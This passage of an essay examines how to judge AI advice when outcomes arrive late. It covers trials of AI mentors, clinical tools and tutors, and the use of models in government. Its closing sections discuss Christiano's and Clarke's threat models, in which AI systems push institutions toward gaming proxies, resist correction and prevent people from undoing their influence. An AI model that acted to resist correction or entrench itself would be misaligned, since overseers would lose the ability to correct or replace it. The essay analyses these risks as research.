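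People can rewrite a CV in three weeks, but they can rarely change careers and find out whether the change was good in that time. The trial is therefore strong evidence that people are willing to act on a chatbot's career advice, but weak evidence about whether the advice is good.

### Advice that may have helped some businesses and harmed others

Business profits respond to advice faster than careers do. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya. About half got an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The others got business guides from the International Labour Organization.

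Earlier research had found that people rarely read such guides, so the guides served as a placebo. Because both groups received something meant to help, they had similar reasons to please the researchers by reporting higher profits. Over the next two months, 97% of the owners completed all four surveys.

On average, the mentor raised an index of profits and revenue by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the trial detected no average effect. Otis and colleagues had registered a plan to compare owners by how well their businesses had been doing. With the mentor, owners below the median did nearly 10% worse and those above it did about 15% better, although that gain could be due to chance. The researchers had also planned to split the owners by gender and by use of ChatGPT, and the difference between strong and weak businesses remained significant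 after they corrected for testing three splits.

The reason for this difference is less certain than the difference itself. The 2024 draft attributed it to the weaker owners asking harder questions. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead concludes that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose different parts of it to carry out. The mentor gave three to five suggestions at a time. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues illustrate how the choice could matter with an owner who might lose money by cutting prices but make money by renting out new gaming accessories.

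If the published explanation is right, experts rating the conversations would have missed the harm, because the advice was much the same. The owners' opinions did not clearly reveal it either. On average, owners with the mentor and owners without it did not differ reliably in how they rated the quality or relevance of the information available to them.

### Better medical notes and uncertain results for patients

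In medicine, researchers can compare what experts think of a decision with what happens to the patient. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must read a red warning before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When GPT-4.1 judged the visits instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care.

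In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That 12% relative reduction is close to the reduction in treatment errors, but it could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show whether fewer recorded errors meant healthier patients.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tried to settle this with a randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learns something from the tool with one patient will remember it with the next.

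Assigning clinicians rather than individual patients makes a trial less informative than its number of patients suggests. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients, or about 91 per clinician. If results for two patients of the same clinician have a correlation of just 0.01, the trial gives about as much information as one that assigned 4,900 patients individually, since 9,347/(1 + 90 × 0.01) ≈ 4,900.

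Experts again preferred the AI group's notes, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in that group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre whose staff took part, announced the results in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The title includes only the favourable result, though the text gives both.

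Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8% with 80% power would take about 146,000 patients, even if the researchers randomized each one individually.

Clinicians also made limited use of the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Good advice can have little effect if people don't follow it, so a trial that measures only the final result cannot distinguish bad advice from ignored advice. Researchers should also record how good the advice was and whether people followed it.

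### Practice with a tutor and an exam without one

Help can improve people's work while they have it and leave them worse off afterwards. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 in school mathematics. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024). One group used textbooks, another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used a chatbot that teachers had instructed to guide pupils through problems without giving the answer.

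The pupils then took an exam without help. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the results below, relative to the textbook group.

| | Practice score | Later exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that guided pupils | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". A school that chose by practice scores would have picked the guiding chatbot, and its pupils would have done about as well in the exam as with textbooks, so the proxy gap would have been close to zero. But if the ordinary chatbot had been the only alternative to textbooks, the school would have picked it and its pupils would have learned less.

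A careers adviser could have the same effect. If it writes excellent job applications, clients may get more interviews this month but be no better at applying for their next job. A trial can check for this by later giving both groups a task to do without the adviser.

### Benefits that lasted after people stopped using an app

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) shows that it can be misleading to judge an app by how long people keep using it, as developers often do. The researchers recruited 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress and gave half of them free access to an app with an AI chatbot and guided exercises. The other half waited six months for access.

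The share of women with access who used the app fell from 82% in the first week to 36% by week 8 and 10% by week 26. Yet their mental health was better than the comparison group's by about 0.30 standard deviations after one and two months, and by 0.25 after six. The researchers also randomly assigned the women with access to keep it for either three or six months. Longer access increased use by 39% but brought no further benefit. A plausible reason is that the women had already learned habits, such as better sleep routines, that they could keep up without the app.

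Before the results were public, Angelucci and colleagues asked economists and mental-health experts to predict them. The forecasters expected a gain of 0.12 standard deviations after eight weeks, less than half the actual effect at two months, although they were fairly accurate about how many women would still be using the app. Anyone who had relied on these forecasts instead of running the trial would have greatly undervalued the app.

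These results look much better than those from the UK, but the trials tested different things. The Mexican women were in distress, used a purpose-built app repeatedly, and were compared with women on a waiting list. The UK participants came from the general population, had one conversation with a general chatbot, and were compared with people who also talked to one. Part of the Mexican gain could come from receiving attention or expecting to improve. To check whether a wish to please the researchers also contributed, Angelucci and colleagues told some women, chosen at random, what the researchers hoped to find. This did not increase the measured effect, so that wish probably explains little of it.

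### Early and later results compared

| Trial | Early measure | Later measure | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, personal advice | Well-being straight after: slightly lower | Well-being after 2–3 weeks: no detectable difference | No, the early loss disappeared |
| Kenya, business mentor | Owners' ratings of information: no clear change | Profits and revenue over two months: no average effect, but losses for weaker businesses | On average, but the average hid the losses |
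| Kenya, Penda Health | Experts' ratings of notes: better | Treatment failure within 14 days: no detectable difference | Unclear, because the trial was too small |
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | Practice scores: higher | Exam without help: lower | No, the sign changed |
| School mathematics, guiding chatbot | Practice scores: much higher | Exam without help: no detectable difference | No, the gain disappeared |
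| Mexico, app use | Use: fell steeply within two months | Mental health after six months: better | No, use understated the benefit |
| Mexico, mental health | Mental health after one month: better | Mental health after six months: better | Yes |

Early and later results clearly agree in only one case, where researchers measured the same outcome twice. This fits the advice of the online-platform experts who favoured early versions of the final metric. But measuring the same outcome twice does not guarantee agreement, since the UK trial did so for well-being and its two results did not clearly agree. The longest follow-up was only six months, whereas researchers have followed some public programmes for decades.

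### Cost and people who drop out

Finding out what happened to people costs far more than the advice itself. At Penda, the model cost about $0.04 per patient, or roughly $190 for everyone in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues decided against extending their trial because detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The Mexican researchers paid each participant $15. At that rate, paying the 78,400 people needed to detect a 2% change in earnings would cost about $1.2 million, before any spending on staff or further surveys.

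Missing replies can skew a trial, as they can skew ratings, if more people drop out of one group than the other. Suppose a careers service follows 1,000 advised and 1,000 unadvised school-leavers, and half of each group are in good jobs after five years. If everyone replies except half of the advised people without good jobs, 500 of the 750 advised people who reply will have good jobs. The adviser will appear to have raised the success rate from 50% to 67%, even though it had no effect.

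Researchers can work out how far the result could be wrong even without knowing who dropped out. For a yes-or-no outcome, they first assume that all the missing people in one group succeeded and all those in the other failed, and then assume the reverse. If 95% of each group reply, as in the UK trial, the two estimates of the effect are 10 percentage points apart. If 82% reply, as in Mexico after six months, they are 36 points apart. If a trial kept 95% of its remaining participants each year, about 20% would be left after 31 years (0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20).

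Researchers can reduce dropout by requiring people to complete several surveys before random assignment. Otis and colleagues admitted only owners who had completed three, which helps explain their 97% completion rate. But the results may not apply to people who wouldn't finish three surveys. To measure earnings, researchers can avoid the dropout problem by using tax records, as they did in Moving to Opportunity, if participants consent at the start and the government allows access.

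### When the model changes before the results arrive

Penda's trial of GPT-4o stopped enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared less than a year later, on 26 June 2026. The outcome took only 14 days to observe, but Agweyu and colleagues still advise readers to treat the findings as a benchmark for one point in time, since newer models are likely to perform differently. The developer of an AI careers adviser might replace the model dozens of times before anyone knew how the first clients' working lives had turned out.

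As a precaution, the service can save every recommendation, along with what the model would have recommended to each person in the comparison group. When a new model arrives, the service can run it on the same people's details and see how often it agrees with the old one. Keeping the old model available would preserve the exact system that the trial tested, but it would be less useful because few people would want advice from a model decades out of date.

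Suppose the old and new models agree for 80% of clients, and the old advice raised those clients' earnings by 3%. For the other 20%, nobody knows the effect of the new advice, but the service is confident that it lies between −10% and +10%. The new model's average effect then lies between 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4% and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4%, so the old trial still supports using it. If the models agree for only half of the clients, the range runs from −3.5% to +6.5%, and the old trial can't show whether the new model helps. The calculation assumes that clients respond to the same recommendation in the same way whichever model gives it. That may not hold if the new model is more persuasive or the labour market has changed since the trial.

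The service can also continue the lottery with each new version, assigning new clients at random to that version, the previous one or the comparison group. It will then have early results, such as whether clients finish their training, for every version, but earnings twenty years later for only the first few. To judge the latest version, the service still has to assume that finishing training leads to the same later earnings as it did for the first clients. Every surrogate index relies on this comparability assumption.

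## Using model advice in government before its results are known

Some ministers already have a language model to consult. A minister usually has one decision to make, long before anyone can know how it turns out, and so can't keep testing an adviser on new cases as a careers service can with new clients.

### What governments use models for

In March 2025 New Scientist reported that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice. He also asked it which podcasts to appear on, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). His successor, Liz Kendall, has said she uses AI personally but not at work. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, uses ChatGPT for background research in his own time but not for ministerial business.

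Government departments have approved AI tools for their staff. HM Treasury (2026) told Parliament in June that its ministers, special advisers and officials can use Microsoft's Copilot and an internal tool, HMT-GPT, which runs on Claude and ChatGPT. It bars them from using consumer chatbots for official business. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025) lets its staff use Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's tools and Napkin AI. Neither list shows whether anyone has asked a model which policy to adopt.

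Officials can check some kinds of work far sooner than others. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides policymaking into collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting, and suggests that models are currently best at drafting. The table adds recommending as a fifth kind of work.

| Task | Preschool example | What officials can check now |
|---|---|---|
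| Collecting | Find the trials of preschool | Whether one they know of is missing |
| Interpreting | Compare the trials' methods and results | Whether the comparison matches the original papers |
| Synthesising | Describe the pattern across trials | Whether the pattern survives when they leave one trial out |
| Drafting | Write the minister's briefing | Whether it is clear and fits the evidence |
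| Recommending | Choose a programme | Whether the argument is sound, but not whether the children will earn more |

In practice, summarizing evidence and recommending policy overlap. A summary that leaves out the Tennessee study is close to a recommendation to fund preschool, even if it never mentions funding. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* cites the 1854 report behind the modern British civil service, which called for officials to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers. An official who lets a model write the first draft gives it part of that influence.

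Nobody can evaluate this influence later without a record of it. In April 2025, the Scottish Government replied to an information request that it had sent officials and ministers no guidance on ChatGPT since the story about Kyle (Scottish Government, 2025). Someone else then asked for its special advisers' exchanges with chatbots between January and 18 June 2025. The government replied in *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* that it held none. The advisers may not have used chatbots, or nobody may have saved the conversations.

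### Models compared with experts and officials

Some researchers ask experts to judge a model's recommendations directly. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) had GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3 write recommendations for public agencies based on evidence from reports. Human judges found most of them highly relevant to the evidence, and subject experts rated most as actionable, meaning that an agency could use them. Bad recommendations can be actionable too. The strict attendance rules that lowered earnings in the earlier preschool example would have been actionable by this definition.

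Others compare a model's choices with those that officials have made. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked models which of two homeless people should get help first, then combined the answers into a ranking. The rankings had almost no correlation with the official scores, and sometimes a negative one. They were also worse than the official scores at predicting who had received services. This result may not apply to national policy, because these were decisions about individuals, and caseworkers know local rules and circumstances that a model may not.

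Models can also be compared with politicians. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares models' reasoning about Romanian bills with the explanatory statements that legislators published with the bills. This tests whether models argue as legislators do, using real bills instead of abstract political quizzes. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asks GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany, and notes that few studies have tested models on such concrete problems.

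*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the ministry's problem, because it tests what happens when a model has to consider the long term. Four models voted on US policies on behalf of 100 fictional Americans. As *delegates*, the models predicted how each person would vote, while as *trustees* they judged what would serve that person best.

In one version of the trustee role, the model scored a yes vote and a no vote from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. These scores are the model's guesses about the next 30 years. The researchers multiplied each period's score by αᵗ, where t runs from 0 for the first period to 5 for the last, and added up the results. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the others, while "no" scores 55 throughout. With α = 1, which counts every period equally, "yes" wins by 340 to 330. With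 α = 0.5, which halves the weight of each successive period, "no" wins by about 108 to 98.

On policies that experts disagree about, giving more weight to the long term moved votes towards the model's default answer, which is the one it gives without a description of a voter.

| Model | Votes matching its default, as delegate | Votes matching its default, as long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
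| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration into the United States, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income profiles.

On five topics where experts broadly agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the long-term votes moved towards the experts. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off, in which trustees do better on well-understood issues but bring more bias to disputed ones. But every model's default already matched the experts on all five topics. A model that simply replaced each voter's opinion with its own would have produced both results, so the experiment cannot show that thinking about the long term improved the models' answers. A minister who asks a model what will be best for the country in thirty years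 should therefore also ask the question without mentioning the future. If the two answers are always the same, the long-term analysis may be adding very little.

### What agreement with experts is worth

In all these comparisons, the standard is what experts, officials or legislators think. Fulay and colleagues say that expert consensus does not guarantee correctness. If nobody has checked the experts' advice against results, a model's agreement with them shows only that it can reproduce their judgement.

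Suppose experts are right about 60% of yes-or-no policy questions, and a model gives the same answer as they do 90% of the time. The model could be right anywhere from 50% of the time, if the experts are right in every disagreement, to 70%, if they are wrong in every disagreement. A perfect model would agree with these experts on only 60% of questions, so it would score much lower on agreement than a model that copied them.

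Disagreement between models and official scores is just as hard to interpret. The models in *Street-Level AI* may have ranked homeless people badly, but their disagreement with the official scores does not show that those scores direct help to the people who would benefit most. A council would still be right not to use the models, because it can explain and defend its own scoring rules to the people it turns away.

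A model's agreement with experts is more informative when the experts have a track record. Weather forecasters and surgeons see the results of their judgements within days or months, but specialists on preschool have seen only a handful of programmes through to adulthood. Long-range forecasts also have a poor record on topics where expertise gives no advantage at short range. Checking the model's advice against expert opinion is a good way for the ministry to catch omitted trials and basic errors, but agreement does little to justify adopting a programme nobody has tried.

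### Asking what would prove the advice wrong

Before acting on a recommendation, the ministry can ask the adviser to explain each step by which the policy is supposed to work, and what officials would see within a year or two if a step failed. For example, the adviser might argue that home visits lead parents to read to their children more, that reading builds vocabulary, and that a larger vocabulary helps at school and later at work. Officials would have reason to doubt this argument if most families refused the visits, if parents read no more than before, or if the children's vocabulary at six was no larger than a comparison group's. Officials should write down these signs, and the figures that would count as failure, before the programme starts, because afterwards they will find it easy to explain away a bad figure.

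A useful sign of success is one that a bad programme would be unlikely to show. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of being good, and attendance rises in 90% of good programmes but also in 80% of bad ones. If attendance rises, the chance that the programme is good increases only to about 63%. If it does not rise, the chance falls to about 43%, so attendance is useful mainly as a warning.

The early sign also has to test the link that is in doubt. For the heart drugs, that was the link between fewer extra heartbeats and fewer deaths. For preschool, it is the link between skills at six and earnings at 35, so a government can use early signs to stop a programme that fails early, but not one that fails as late as Tennessee's did.

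### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of being worth £10 million to the country and a 40% chance of being worth −£20 million. Adopting it outright has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, or −£2 million, so the ministry should turn it down even though it will probably succeed.

A pilot costing 1 can change this. Let q be the chance that its early signal is right, whether the programme is good or bad, and suppose the ministry adopts the programme only after a good signal. The plan is worth

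0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 20 − 1 = 14q − 9.

| Chance that the signal is right | Value of running the pilot |
|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 |
| 64.3% | 0 |
| 80% | +2.2 |
| 100% | +5.0 |

Whether to run a pilot depends on how well early results predict late ones. Even an early signal that has never been wrong would need a record of seven programmes to show with 95% confidence that it is right at least 64% of the time (0.64⁷ ≈ 0.04). None of the early measures in the long-running public programmes had a record of more than four.

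The pilot's value also depends on which mistakes its signal makes. Suppose a signal correctly identifies 80% of good programmes but only 40% of bad ones, as might happen if almost every preschool raises test scores at first. It is right 64% of the time, yet the pilot is worth −1. A signal that correctly identifies 60% of good programmes and 80% of bad ones is right 68% of the time, and the pilot is worth +1. When a failure loses twice as much as a success gains, the ministry should choose the measure that best identifies failures.

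Delay reduces these values a little. If the pilot takes three years and the ministry discounts at 3.5% a year, the value with a signal that is 80% accurate falls from 2.2 to about 1.9. A more serious problem is that a pilot may have better staff and keener families than a national programme would, which would make its signal less accurate than it looks.

### Reversible steps and expiry dates

If the ministry can undo a programme with little loss, it may not need a pilot. Suppose it introduces the same programme nationwide and two years later gets a signal that is right 80% of the time. Repealing a bad programme then cuts the loss from 20 to 5, while repealing a good one by mistake cuts the gain from 10 to 2. Starting at once and repealing after a bad signal is therefore worth about +1.8, nearly as much as the pilot.

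This only works if the ministry repeals the programme after a bad signal. By then the programme has employees, contractors and grateful parents, and a minister has praised it in public, all of which can make repeal harder. If a bad signal leads to repeal only half the time, the value falls to −0.08, so the ministry would do better not to start.

An expiry date makes ending the programme the default, so its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. The date should fall after the deciding evidence is due. A five-year limit, with renewal depending on test scores, would have caught the problem in Tennessee but might have ended Boston's programme before its benefits appeared. The law that sets the date should also name the results on which renewal depends, and allow a further limited term if the important ones are not yet available.

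Some decisions are hard to reverse. A government that closes its state nurseries cannot easily rehire the same teachers three years later. When two options have similar expected value, a government should prefer the one that is easier to reverse, because model advice about both may be wrong in ways that nobody has measured.

### Stages, lotteries and money for later

A government that lacks the money or staff to start everywhere at once can decide by lottery which districts go first. If a district's turn to offer preschool comes in the third year, the children who were four in the first year never get a place, and researchers can compare their earnings at 35 with those of children in the first districts. The Texas study used a similar difference in timing, but with a lottery, researchers would not have to wonder whether the early districts were already improving.

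Assigning districts by lottery gives a less precise estimate than assigning children by lottery. If each district has 200 four-year-olds, and the later earnings of two children from the same district have a correlation of 0.01, detecting a 2% change in earnings requires about 234,000 children instead of 78,400. That is nearly 1,200 districts, more than many countries have. Where more families apply than a district can serve, allocating places by lottery gives better evidence and is easy to explain to parents.

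Somebody has to pay for the comparison decades later, when the minister who ordered it has left office. If a fund earns 3.5% a year above inflation, about $400,000 set aside at the start will cover the $1.2 million needed to pay 78,400 people for one survey after 31 years. It is more important to collect the list of lottery winners, parents' consent to link tax records, and the full text of the model's advice with its forecasts at the start, because money cannot recover them later. With these, a researcher in 2057 can judge both the programme and the adviser.

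### Will measurable goals push out the others?

All these procedures require institutions to keep caring about the true outcome when a proxy is easier to report. Christiano fears that they will not. In *What failure looks like*, he imagines lawmakers optimising legislation to appear to solve problems, eventually by making the problems harder for people to see, and police forces driving down complaints, eventually by suppressing them. He expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. He also expects that a country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily.

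Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016) had described something similar in ordinary organisations, where a strong metric replaces a goal that nobody has stated clearly. Christiano adds a process of selection. He argues that institutions with measurable goals already tend to succeed more and gain resources, and that AI trained by trial and error would increase their advantage. He explained to Ngo that he does not assume competition will become fiercer.

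The size of that advantage matters a great deal. Suppose two groups of institutions start with equal resources, and those with measurable goals grow by 3% a year while the others grow by 2%. After 31 years, the first group has 58% of their combined resources. If AI raises the first group's growth to 7% a year, that group's share is 82% instead.

Ngo doubted that public institutions face this kind of pressure. Politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP, even though GDP is about as measurable as a goal can be, and he wrote that he would be happy if voters scrutinised laws at all. He also argued that organisations that pursue bad proxies suffer for it. For example, a company that pursues revenue growth above all else is more likely to go bankrupt than one that pursues sustainable growth. Large companies have enough cash to resist short-term pressure, and governments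 already regulate finance, health and education to prevent much smaller harms than those Christiano describes. The effects of millions of systems pursuing different simple targets might also cancel out.

Christiano replied that money, users and survival can also be measured over long periods, and that firms benefit because their short-term measures lead naturally into these long-term ones. Charities with a single bottom-line figure also seem better at pursuing what it measures. He thought the advantage arose mainly because an organisation with a clear number to raise is less likely to pursue conflicting goals. Ngo accepted that the danger is greater where an organisation's success depends on politicians who look only at measurable results. He later noted that he had misread part of Christiano's argument and no longer fully endorsed his own criticism.

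Ngo's point about reality is strong for companies but much weaker for long-range policy. A firm that misjudges its customers may fail within a few years. But if a ministry pays preschool providers by children's scores on letter tests, a provider that drills letter names will expand, and it won't go bankrupt if those children are doing poorly at 35. Ordinary experience better supports his point about politicians, but ministers who ignore GDP can still pay contractors by results. Neither side has measured how often institutions with measurable goals displace the rest, so the general claim is still a conjecture.

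Another critic cited the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method of optimisation in the late 1940s and used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan contained 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually went back to eating sensibly. The critic argued that people soon notice where a new method doesn't work and stop using it there. One reply was that Dantzig could read the plan and refuse it, whereas Christiano's systems act with some independence. Advisers are more like Dantzig's computer, as long as somebody reads the advice and the mistake is as obvious as the vinegar. The mistake would be harder to see in a plan for a programme that raises test scores at age six but lowers them at 12.

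### Whether institutions could turn back

If measurable goals did begin to take over, people might not correct the mistake. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives five possible reasons: short-term competition, lobbying by those who benefit, uncertainty about whether things are getting worse, dependence on the systems, and resistance from the systems themselves. As an example of competition, Clarke describes a police chief who realises that a predictive algorithm treats people unfairly but keeps using it, because dropping it might raise the department's reported crime rate and damage the chief's career.

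His historical example is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rivals had them, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, but the Māori as a group lost much of their control over their future.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the New Zealand comparison fitted well but questioned the one about policing. He suggested that even after careful thought, people might prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased officers. He also expected AI systems to replace individual workers before they replaced whole institutions, which would leave institutions about as easy to understand as they are now. A commenter objected that it is much harder to find out why an algorithm put a post in someone's feed than to ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page.

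Shah considered dependence and resistance the most likely causes of a permanent loss of control. Christiano said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that once a collective system is much more powerful than the people it serves, they have no alternative to it and it could stop them from undoing the change. A ministry that consults HMT-GPT today is not in this position. But dependence can begin with an ordinary decision, such as to stop hiring analysts because the model writes good briefings. After ten years, the department would have nobody who could check the advice or manage without it, so the expiry date on the model's contract would do little to end its use.

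Ngo has since moved closer to this concern, though not in reply to Christiano. In his March 2026 essay *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, he argues that the short-term benefits of efficiency are easy to quantify, while the long-term value of being able to manage without others is not. His examples include free trade, which brought the United States measurable gains but left its military supply chains dependent on China.

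A ministry could protect its independence from the model by choosing a tenth of its policy questions at random and having officials answer them without it. These answers would take longer and might be somewhat worse. But the officials would stay in practice, unlike the pupils who did worse in their exam after relying on a chatbot, and researchers could later compare these decisions with those the model influenced.
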